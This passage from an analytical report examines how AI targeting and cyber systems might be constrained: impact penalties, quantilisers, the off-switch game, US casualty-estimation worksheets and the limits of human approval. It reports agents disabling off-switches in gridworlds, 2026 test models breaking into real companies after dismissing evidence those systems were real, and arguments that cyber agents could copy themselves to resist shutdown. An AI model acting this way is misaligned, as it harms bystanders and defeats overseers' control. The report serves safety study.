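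Gains in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals count as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes able to pursue almost any goal. The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in the tests, apparently because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

Turner and colleagues tested both penalties in gridworlds, small game boards where an agent moves one square at a time. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

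| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase, then letting it break after all | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

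The relative reachability agent disabled the off-switch because its penalty covers only losses. It also put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, and so an intact vase counted as a change. Krakovna and colleagues fixed the vase problem by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. The successful attainable-utility agent needed a perfect model of its world to look nine steps ahead, and a version without such a model disabled the off-switch.

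*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the method to SafeLife, a larger game with chaotic patterns of living cells. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. These experiments showed that the formulas can work, but they were run in worlds with few objects and no enemy.

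### Why weapons are a hard case for impact penalties

A robot that carries boxes should change little, but a weapon's purpose is to destroy things. Suppose destroying ten tanks is worth 100 points and counts as ten units of change, while bombing a hospital's generator, which also powers an enemy workshop, is worth 10 points and counts as one unit. The system attacks both targets if β, the penalty per unit of change, is below 10 and neither if it is above 10, so no setting of β spares the generator and still permits the attack on the tanks.

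Designers could exempt tanks from the penalty, but then they would have to list the changes they want, which amounts to listing the permitted targets. The penalty could still discourage additional damage around those targets.

The penalty also measures the wrong party's losses, because attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out. A loitering munition loses all its options when it explodes, so, taken literally, the formula gives the same penalty for hitting a tank as for hitting a hospital. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal similarly ended the game, and the agent never reached it when λ was above 1. Designers could add an auxiliary goal, such as keeping the hospital supplied with power, but then they would be listing harms again.

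According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), side-effect methods typically measure change from a baseline in which the agent takes no action. Krakovna and colleagues show the weakness of this baseline with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. In war, the baseline includes what the enemy would do if the system did nothing. If the software predicts that retreating troops will blow up a power station on Thursday, it incurs almost no penalty for destroying the station on Tuesday. The town loses two days of electricity if the prediction is right and much more if it is wrong.

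Using the starting state as the baseline can instead lead a system to prevent changes that other people make. In one of the gridworlds, agents with this baseline took away a dish of sushi that a person was about to eat, because eating it would have been an irreversible change. A military system with the same baseline would have a reason to stop an aid agency from handing out flour.

A better baseline for a planning tool might be a plan that a careful staff has already approved. The penalty would then apply to destruction beyond that plan. But someone has to write the plan first, and the software could make only limited improvements to it.

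### Choosing at random among ordinary plans

A quantiliser limits how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in a 2016 paper. The system starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a human staff might produce, and ranks them by how well they score on its goal. It then picks at random from the best fraction q. If D(a) is the probability of plan a among ordinary plans, the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of an ordinary plan.

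For example, take 100 equally likely plans that cause an average of 0.5 deaths each, or 50 in total. With q at 0.1, the system picks one of the ten best-scoring plans. In the worst case, those ten plans cause all 50 deaths, an average of five each, which is the bound. A maximiser takes the top plan, which could cause all 50 deaths by itself. It might also invent a plan outside the list, and no bound would apply to that plan.

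*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but the hardest possible search might find the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For targeting, the obvious source is past plans, some of which included strikes on power grids. If five of 100 ordinary plans attack the grid and all five score in the top ten, a quantiliser that picks at random from those ten attacks the grid half the time, compared with one time in twenty for the staff.

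According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. With q at 0.1, one choice can make an action ten times as likely as it is among ordinary plans, and three choices in a row can make a particular sequence a thousand times as likely. A campaign consists of many such choices, so the simple bound would hold only if the system chose whole campaigns at random.

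Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. The agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three games. The only quantiliser that clearly beat an agent trained to copy human players was the one with q at 0.01 in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than the copying agent.

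*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says quantilisers are unlikely to bring enough benefit to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict all of a system's planning, including the harmless parts. This restriction would be a disadvantage to an army whenever the most effective plan was also the least harmful.

### Do capable agents avoid harm that nobody told them to count?

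Current language models take their goals in words, so they can in principle consider bystanders even when the goal does not mention them. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually took two extra units. The tractors never ran out of fuel. Hitting a rock used up ten units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks.

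One version of the instructions listed the model's morality among the scoring criteria, without saying what counted as moral. With this criterion, five of the seven models that reason before answering drove over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. Without it, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over more than 84 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 0.4 per cent to 100 per cent. When the researchers told two models that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent.

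Models may well value civilians more than simulated opossums, so the rates don't carry over to targeting. The difference between the versions is more informative because it shows how much the rates depended on what the goal counted. The moral instruction was also fragile, since adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 per cent to 18 per cent. The instruction also didn't reduce how much corn the models took from a neighbour's field, a harm that was never pointed out in the game. Reverberating effects are harms of that kind, since a target list doesn't show that a hospital depends on the next substation.

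Tests of office and coding agents show the same difficulty with hidden connections. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on ordinary tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, the model changed something the user had not authorised. The rate was 9.4 per cent when the item was isolated and 22.1 per cent when it was linked to others, such as a meeting in a recurring series. The test counted even trivial changes, and many of the unauthorised changes happened because the model guessed what an ambiguous request meant.

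Stating the permitted scope can greatly reduce how often an agent acts beyond its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured such actions in about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

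A statement of scope is less useful when the agent cannot foresee what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gave agents routine commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files, and no agent reliably prevented the damage without help. A file system that held changes for review let agents or users undo the damage, but in one case an agent saw that its command had altered two settings files and accepted the changes as expected fixes. This safeguard would not work for an air strike, because its effects cannot be reversed.

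### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. One model scores possible actions for usefulness, while five weaker models score them for problems such as harm and dishonesty. An action's penalty is the total difference between its problem scores and those of a safe baseline action. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty.

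People set a target rate of violations, and the software adjusts λ to meet it. With a target of 5 per cent and the step size from the experiment, λ rises by 0.095 after a violation and falls by 0.005 after a clean step, so it takes nineteen clean steps to offset the rise from one violation.

The method was tested on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten runs.

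| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no apparent loss of reward, but the strictest reduced reward by more than a quarter. The method guarantees only a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also works only if the harm can be observed soon after each action. Deaths from a blackout may take weeks to appear, and λ rises only after they do. In targeting, the system would become more careful in response to violations, and each of those could be the bombing of a clinic.

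### Who sets the price of a life?

In each of these methods, a number (the ceiling c, the weight β or λ, or the fraction q) sets how much harm is accepted for military success. In the airfield example, cutting the power instead of burning the depot raises the chance of success by seven percentage points and kills 26 more people. A system that prefers the power cut treats one percentage point of success as worth at least 3.7 lives, and no one can determine from data whether that is right.

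The law does not set the number either, and attackers are expected to make this judgement for each attack. An engineer who fixes one value at the factory makes that judgement in advance for every attack. A commander could instead set a ceiling for each operation, within what the law allows, and still apply the proportionality test to every plan that falls under the ceiling.

Leaving out an explicit number does not remove the trade-off. In the tractor game, Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17 per cent of the animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it used eight, although nobody told it what an animal was worth. Lawyers can at least challenge a written ceiling beforehand, and investigators can read it afterwards.

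### A system that is unsure of its goal

Designers could make the system uncertain about the right goal instead of trying to write it, so that the system has a reason to consult people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility U without knowing exactly what U is. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

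Suppose a proposed strike has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the commander and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20, perhaps because of a hospital the system doesn't know about. Striking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting for the commander's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the commander would stop a bad strike. The system therefore has no incentive to disable its off-switch. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that this holds whenever the human decides rationally and the system is uncertain whether the action's value to the human is positive or negative.

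The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the commander makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting as long as e is below 46 per cent. But if the system is 95 per cent sure that the strike is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5 − 10.5e. It then does better by bypassing any commander who errs more than about 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A confident system could treat an officer with seconds to judge each target as equally unreliable. The game also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, whereas a mobile launcher may escape in the meantime.

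More uncertainty makes the robot defer more but also makes it less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as a planner with hundreds of possible targets does.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each know things the other does not. Even an AI that shares the human's goals may then avoid deferring to the human, and giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A targeting system that combines thousands of sensor readings will often have information its commander lacks.

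The main criticism is that the robot must start with the right range of possible goals. Turner and colleagues note that Carey demonstrated this in 2018. If every goal the robot considers ignores the water supply, it can be very unsure which goal is correct and still have no reason to ask about water.

The robot in the game defers to the human because its goal is to maximise that human's utility. In a military headquarters, that human is the commander. If the commander is willing to black out a city, a perfectly deferential system will do it, because the residents' interests affect its choice only as far as the commander cares about them.

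## When does human authorisation stop a harmful strike?

Human authorisation stops a harmful strike when the person who must approve it knows about the harm, has time to think and is free to refuse. In America's recent wars, lawyers and commanders have refused strikes that might have killed civilians, but a general approved one without knowing that more than 100 civilians were in the building. For strikes on infrastructure, the casualty estimate that helps determine who must approve them also leaves out deaths from a blackout.

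### Three points at which a person can decide

A person can approve each target, approve a whole mission within set limits, or supervise the weapon and veto a strike it is about to make.

| Form | What the person knows | Time to decide | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | The object itself, usually from images and an intelligence file | Days for a planned target, minutes or seconds for a moving one | The weapon holds fire unless it already has approval |
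| Approval of a mission | The target profile, area, period and number of strikes, but not which objects the weapon will hit | Hours or days before launch | The weapon carries on within its limits |
| Supervision with a veto | The strike the machine is about to make | Often seconds | The weapon strikes, unless its designers made it stop when it loses contact |

Approvers have the most information when they approve each target individually, but jamming can make a weapon that needs this approval useless against moving targets. Jamming matters much less for a fixed target such as a power station, because someone can approve the coordinates before launch.

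The user approves a mission when activating an autonomous weapon. The approver may have days to decide and a legal adviser, but if the objective is broad, they do not even have a target profile to assess.

A supervisor with a veto can stop a harmful strike only by noticing the mistake, deciding to intervene and sending the order before the weapon fires. If the weapon is set to fire unless it receives a veto, losing the communications link removes this protection. Designers can make the weapon stop when the link is lost, but an enemy could then disable it with a jammer, so armies have a reason to choose the riskier setting. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that armies must combine supervision with limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings.

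Armies also mix these forms of authorisation. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), American officers could accept a set number of expected civilian deaths in an area as small as a city block, for a period of hours, in the air war against Islamic State. Commanders still had to judge the individual strikes.

### How American forces estimate civilian casualties

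US forces predict civilian harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The edition that followed the campaign against Islamic State is classified, according to Defense Daily, but older ones are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) reduces the procedure to five questions:

1. Can the analyst identify the object, with reasonable certainty, as a legitimate target?
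2. Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analysis has up to five levels. At the first level, the analyst draws a hazard area wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If that area contains nothing civilian and the target raises no other concern, the rating is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon and stricter rules for using it.

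Only the fifth level counts people. For each building or outdoor space affected, the formula is:

casualties = (area ÷ 1,000 sq ft) × share affected × people per 1,000 sq ft × casualty factor

The casualty factor is usually 1, but falls to 0.25 if only the outer half of the hazard area reaches the building. The analyst adds any casualties expected from toxic clouds, floods or similar hazards, and any involuntary human shields. If the target is a dual-use building and intelligence staff have made no separate estimate, everyone expected inside counts as a civilian casualty.

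The method doesn't account for unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, or for weapons that malfunction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) also excludes secondary explosions, such as those from a weapons cache. Both editions warn commanders not to treat the result as exact. The formula depends on the answer to the first question. If the file lists a school as a factory, the analyst will use the population density of a factory. The 2009 edition notes that misidentified targets caused most incidents of collateral damage.

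### Which strikes go to a higher level?

The analyst compares the estimate with the casualty cut-off in the operation's rules of engagement. If the estimate is at or below the cut-off, the strike rates "low". If it is higher, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless they have delegated that power. The cut-off is policy, not a legal test, so a strike below it can still be legally disproportionate and one above it can be lawful.

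| Date | Place | Cut-off | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Iraq | 30 | Drinkall; Defense Daily |
| From 2007 | Iraq | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| 2008 | Afghanistan, urban strikes | 35 | Drinkall |
| 2010 | Afghanistan | 9 | Military Times |
| April 2016 | Iraq and Syria | Up to 10 in several areas | Military Times |

None of these figures comes from a published order. Drinkall takes the 30 and the 35 from a 2014 study by the law professor Gregory McNeal, who pieced together thresholds from leaked documents and testimony. McNeal cites Soldz (2008) for the 30 and Priest and Arkin (2011) for the 35. Defense Daily supports the 30, but the 35 depends on this one chain of citations. The 26 and the nine come from one retired officer, and the ten from serving officials, all of whom spoke anonymously.

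The cut-off also depended on the kind of operation. In May 2013 President Obama promised that no lethal strike on a terrorist would go ahead without "near-certainty" that it would harm no civilians. PBS reported that the White House later said this standard did not apply to the bombing of Iraq and Syria.

The Pentagon dropped numerical cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they were neither effective nor useful. The Pentagon continued to estimate casualties, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still list a casualty worksheet among the materials for their training course.

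### How a blackout can stay below the cut-off

In the earlier river example, which used invented numbers, a strike on the regional grid killed ten people directly and sixty through the blackout. Suppose the target is the grid's control centre, with 10,000 square feet of floor space and 0.6 people per 1,000 square feet at night. The formula gives 10 × 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 6 casualties. A nearby block of flats has 40,000 square feet, a tenth of it in the outer half of the hazard area, and four people per 1,000 square feet. That adds 40 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.25 = 4, for a total of ten.

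An estimate of ten deaths is above only one cut-off in the table, the nine for Afghanistan in 2010. Under the others, including a limit of exactly ten, a field commander could approve the strike. An estimate that included all seventy deaths would be twice the highest cut-off, and the decision would go to Washington, but the worksheet has no line for people who lose electricity or water.

The same gap exists for power lines. The 2015 edition classes lines that carry electricity to civilians as protected objects. But if a strike on another target cannot avoid damaging one, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still rate the strike "low", whether the line supplies a farm or a hospital, provided there are no other civilian concerns.

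Other rules can require more senior approval for such a strike. The rules of engagement may forbid attacks on dual-use objects or let only senior officers authorise them. Commanders can also class a target as "sensitive" because of the likely damage to civilian property or the political consequences, whatever the casualty estimate. These safeguards help only if someone has written the right rule or recognised the danger. Requiring senior approval for every proposed strike on power or water would be more reliable. The senior approver would also need a separate assessment of what depends on the target, because the worksheet would still show ten casualties.

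### Do senior approvers refuse?

Senior approvers and their lawyers have sometimes stopped a strike. On 7 October 2001 an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians, and the general in charge held fire. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who was there, told Defense Daily that the four were bodyguards. Omar escaped, and the military then began setting casualty limits in advance so that commanders would not lose such chances. A retired officer told Military Times that in 2014 commanders located seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa, but put them off limits because civilians were too close.

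Requests to exceed the limit seem to have met less resistance. Gersten later helped run the campaign against Islamic State and sometimes needed approval for strikes expected to cause 14 or 15 civilian casualties. He said that General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, agreed "100 times out of 100". Perhaps Gersten only asked when the case was strong, or perhaps approval had become a formality. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which, because it leaves out the strikes that officers never proposed.

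If headquarters almost always agrees, letting field commanders decide should make little difference. Consistent with this, a report summarised by The Soufan Center found that delegating approval was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties during the campaign. A casualty cut-off may have more of its effect before anyone asks for approval. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when commanders set a limit of one or five, because the message from the top is clear. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs the war, giving groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

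An approver also cannot refuse a strike because of facts nobody has reported. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

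Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer, told Defense Daily that the military never compares predicted deaths with actual deaths, because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. The Pentagon says it routinely updates its estimation method with data from strikes. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, sees differences between predicted and actual harm and wants statistics on how well the tools work. Without those statistics, an approver can hardly tell whether strikes predicted to kill ten people tend to kill two or forty.

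### How well do people check a machine's advice?

People who review a machine's proposals are prone to automation bias, which means they rely too much on automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

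People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to trained officers. But it gives some reason to doubt that a short briefing on AI is enough, since officers might learn just enough to trust it too much.

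*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on a task closer to targeting. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, judged which group one of them belonged to, and then heard a robot's opinion. Although the robot's answers were random, participants reversed their judgement in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell by roughly a fifth from about 70 per cent. They could not look at the image again or consult another source, and an officer who sees only what the targeting software displays is similarly limited.

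Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for hidden tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of targets behaved the same way, they would let through 35 of the 500 wrong targets in a list of 1,000 from very poor software, and three of the ten in a list of the same length from much better software. The better software would still be safer overall, but reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors.

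The reported reviews in Gaza were too short for much checking. Using the figures in the intelligence officers' account of Lavender, which the Israeli army disputes, one person spending 20 seconds per name could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A quick check that the target was a man could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group.

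Language models could make proposed strikes harder to check. Drinkall warns that they produce fluent, persuasive reasons for the plans they recommend, which may make a weak plan look well considered. An officer who reads a persuasive argument for bombing a substation still has to find out what else the substation supplies.

### Should the law insist on human control?

Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats have argued about its meaning ever since. Some prefer "appropriate levels of human judgement" or "sufficient human involvement". Boulanin and colleagues find that the proposals require people to exert some control over the use of force in specific attacks, but differ on how and when. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, asks for a way to suspend or abort an attack quickly. Drinkall argues that planning software needs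 another test, which is whether the operator has the time and understanding to compare the machine's options critically.

Supporters of requiring human authorisation argue that only a person can judge whether harm is excessive in a particular attack. They also argue that if nobody decides on a strike, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for it. The law of armed conflict addresses people, as the lawyer Marco Sassòli points out, so a machine cannot obey or break it.

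Critics reply that people make fatal mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack. Critics add that approval becomes routine when requests are frequent, and that an enemy can jam the communications link that approval depends on.

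The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that a person doesn't improve every decision, especially one made in minutes under threat. It is much weaker evidence about strikes on infrastructure, because a planner choosing a power station as a target usually has time to consult engineers and lawyers. Jamming also doesn't matter if approval comes before launch. But the objection about routine approval applies fully to infrastructure, because an approver can miss a power station on a long list with hundreds of depots and radars.

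Approval can also do harm if it only provides someone to blame. An officer with seconds to review each target may be held responsible for a choice the software effectively made. People can also blame an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect action, an idea Drinkall cites as "agency laundering". A record of what the approver saw, and for how long, would help investigators in either case.

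### What an approver needs

The time available to review each target depends largely on staffing. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. Reviewing each for half an hour would have taken about 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military could staff this, although legal advisers and engineers who understand power grids are scarcer than analysts. An army without enough reviewers can approve fewer targets per day, or spend most of its review time on the targets that civilians depend on.

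The person authorising a strike needs information from a source other than the system that proposed the target. If a database entry is wrong, a second officer who reads the same entry adds almost no protection. The 2009 edition required collateral damage estimates to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. At Minab, recent images would have shown the school. For a power station, the independent source could be an engineer who has a map of the grid and has not seen the software's recommendation.

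Reviewers have more time for each request when they receive fewer, but those requests must include the strikes that most need review. Suppose software filters the requests and sends officers only those with high casualty estimates. The request to strike the control centre in the example above, with its estimate of ten, might never reach an officer. A filter should therefore select by type of target as well as by casualty estimate.

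The power to refuse a strike does little to prevent harm if refusing damages an officer's career or if the software immediately proposes the same target again. An army can test whether its reviewers use that power by adding fictitious targets with known faults to the review queue, with safeguards so that nobody can act on them. If reviewers approve a fictitious substation whose file shows it supplies a hospital, the army learns that its review is failing before a real strike depends on it.

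## Do the same limits work for weapons that act through computer networks?

The same limits are harder to apply to weapons that act through computer networks. Software needs no fuel, so it has no natural time limit, and few boundaries on the internet match who owns which computer. A limit can still work if something outside the software enforces it, but enforcement becomes difficult once the weapon is running on other people's machines.

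### Why losing control of software could be worse than losing a drone

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attacks on computers without a person directing each step. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one. They argue that such agents could nevertheless lead to a catastrophe, meaning enormous losses from an event whose probability may be low or unknown. Their argument has five premises:

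1. AI tools can already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, so building an agent is mostly a matter of joining them together.
2. States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water.
3. Rivalry will push states to use them before testing is complete.
4. An agent that runs on computers needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance.
5. It could spread copies of itself across many networks, and then shutting down one computer would not stop it.

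Some states already use cyberattacks to threaten infrastructure, because cutting off a population's power or water is a strong form of pressure. A small state might want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an attack kills the country's leaders. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that starts with the broad objective of disrupting another country's elections.

A drone that its operators can no longer control stops when its fuel runs out, and Dubber and Lazar compare its loss to an industrial accident. If an agent had copies in many countries, defenders would have to find every one to stop it. Designers could build the agent to copy itself, or it could reason that spare copies would help it achieve its goal by making it harder to stop.

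### NotPetya: damage without a goal

NotPetya, a cyber weapon that used no AI, spread far beyond its target. The United States and Britain attribute it to Russia's military. It began destroying data in Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and soon disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many other firms, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from NotPetya and another program, WannaCry, at more than $14 billion.

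NotPetya is good evidence for the premise that software needs no supplies, and it shows how much damage a small program can do by copying itself. But it had no goals, so it is not evidence of how a weapon with goals would behave. It spread wherever it could, like a mine whose target profile fits almost anything. It could not work out that a blackout would help Russia and then target a power station, or change its approach when defenders responded. An agent that could do those things might cause more damage, or it might cause less if its designers gave it a narrow target and it kept to that target.

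### AI models that entered the wrong companies

During security tests in 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations. Most of the known cases involved "capture the flag", an exercise in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company has disclosed four such incidents.

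| Model | What it did | How it explained its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted an account | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise | It lost access |
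| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a stranger's system and read personal data | Treated the system as part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |

In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) revised that view, finding that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to finish the task.

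The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions included a clear statement that the systems were real. In replays, adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live public host made it abandon its planned route.

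Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation put pressure on the models to misbehave, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates.

According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said the intrusions did no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment. Anthropic reached a similar judgement in July and changed it after a closer look, so Google's deserves some caution. Meta's Muse Spark also exploited a flaw in another company's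 security, according to a CNN report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The testing firm Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, so they share a cause and are not independent evidence of how often such incidents happen.

OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reports on an independent investigation. Britain's AI Security Institute gave models internet access on purpose, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents took unsanctioned action 19 times in 122 attempts at two exercises, but all of these actions failed and caused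 no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes.

These models were solving an exercise, not operating as weapons. Nobody told them to damage infrastructure, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a military agent would attack a power station. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warns that similar gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure, but this is a forecast.

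The incidents are much better evidence about scope constraints. Anthropic's models had a narrow goal, but their prompts did not name the systems they were allowed to attack. The testers relied on the machines being cut off from the internet. That barrier was missing, so the only remaining limit was the models' own judgement about which computers belonged to the exercise.

### How strong is the argument in late 2026?

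Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents can work unsupervised in computer networks, because software can interpret networks more easily than battlefields and even simple programs have done enormous damage. Critics can object that the agents are too fragile for this, since models mishandle unfamiliar situations and an enemy will try to deceive them. The 2026 tests mostly support Dubber and Lazar. The models badly misread where they were, but these errors didn't stop them and made them more dangerous to bystanders.

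The tests also fill the argument's largest gap in 2025. Dubber and Lazar said then that the weakest link was the final stage of an attack, when an agent has to decide what to do with its access. Since then, Anthropic's models have worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and changed their plans when one failed. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) write in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws across critical infrastructure.

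Another objection is that defenders would notice a large model copying itself. Dubber and Lazar answer that companies have repeatedly failed to notice transfers of hundreds of gigabytes in time. A model might therefore copy itself undetected, but a capable one would still need a lot of computing power to run. Dubber and Lazar concede that spreading it across scattered computers would make it slow and hard to coordinate, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years.

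The argument's weakest premise is now that an agent could keep copying itself. Anthropic reported in July that Claude had not copied itself out of the test environment in any of the first three incidents. A state could deliberately place copies on many machines, but it would know where they had started. Entering a company's database also doesn't show that an agent could shut down a country's electricity. The argument justifies preparing for such agents, but the evidence for a global emergency is much weaker than the evidence for break-ins at the wrong companies.

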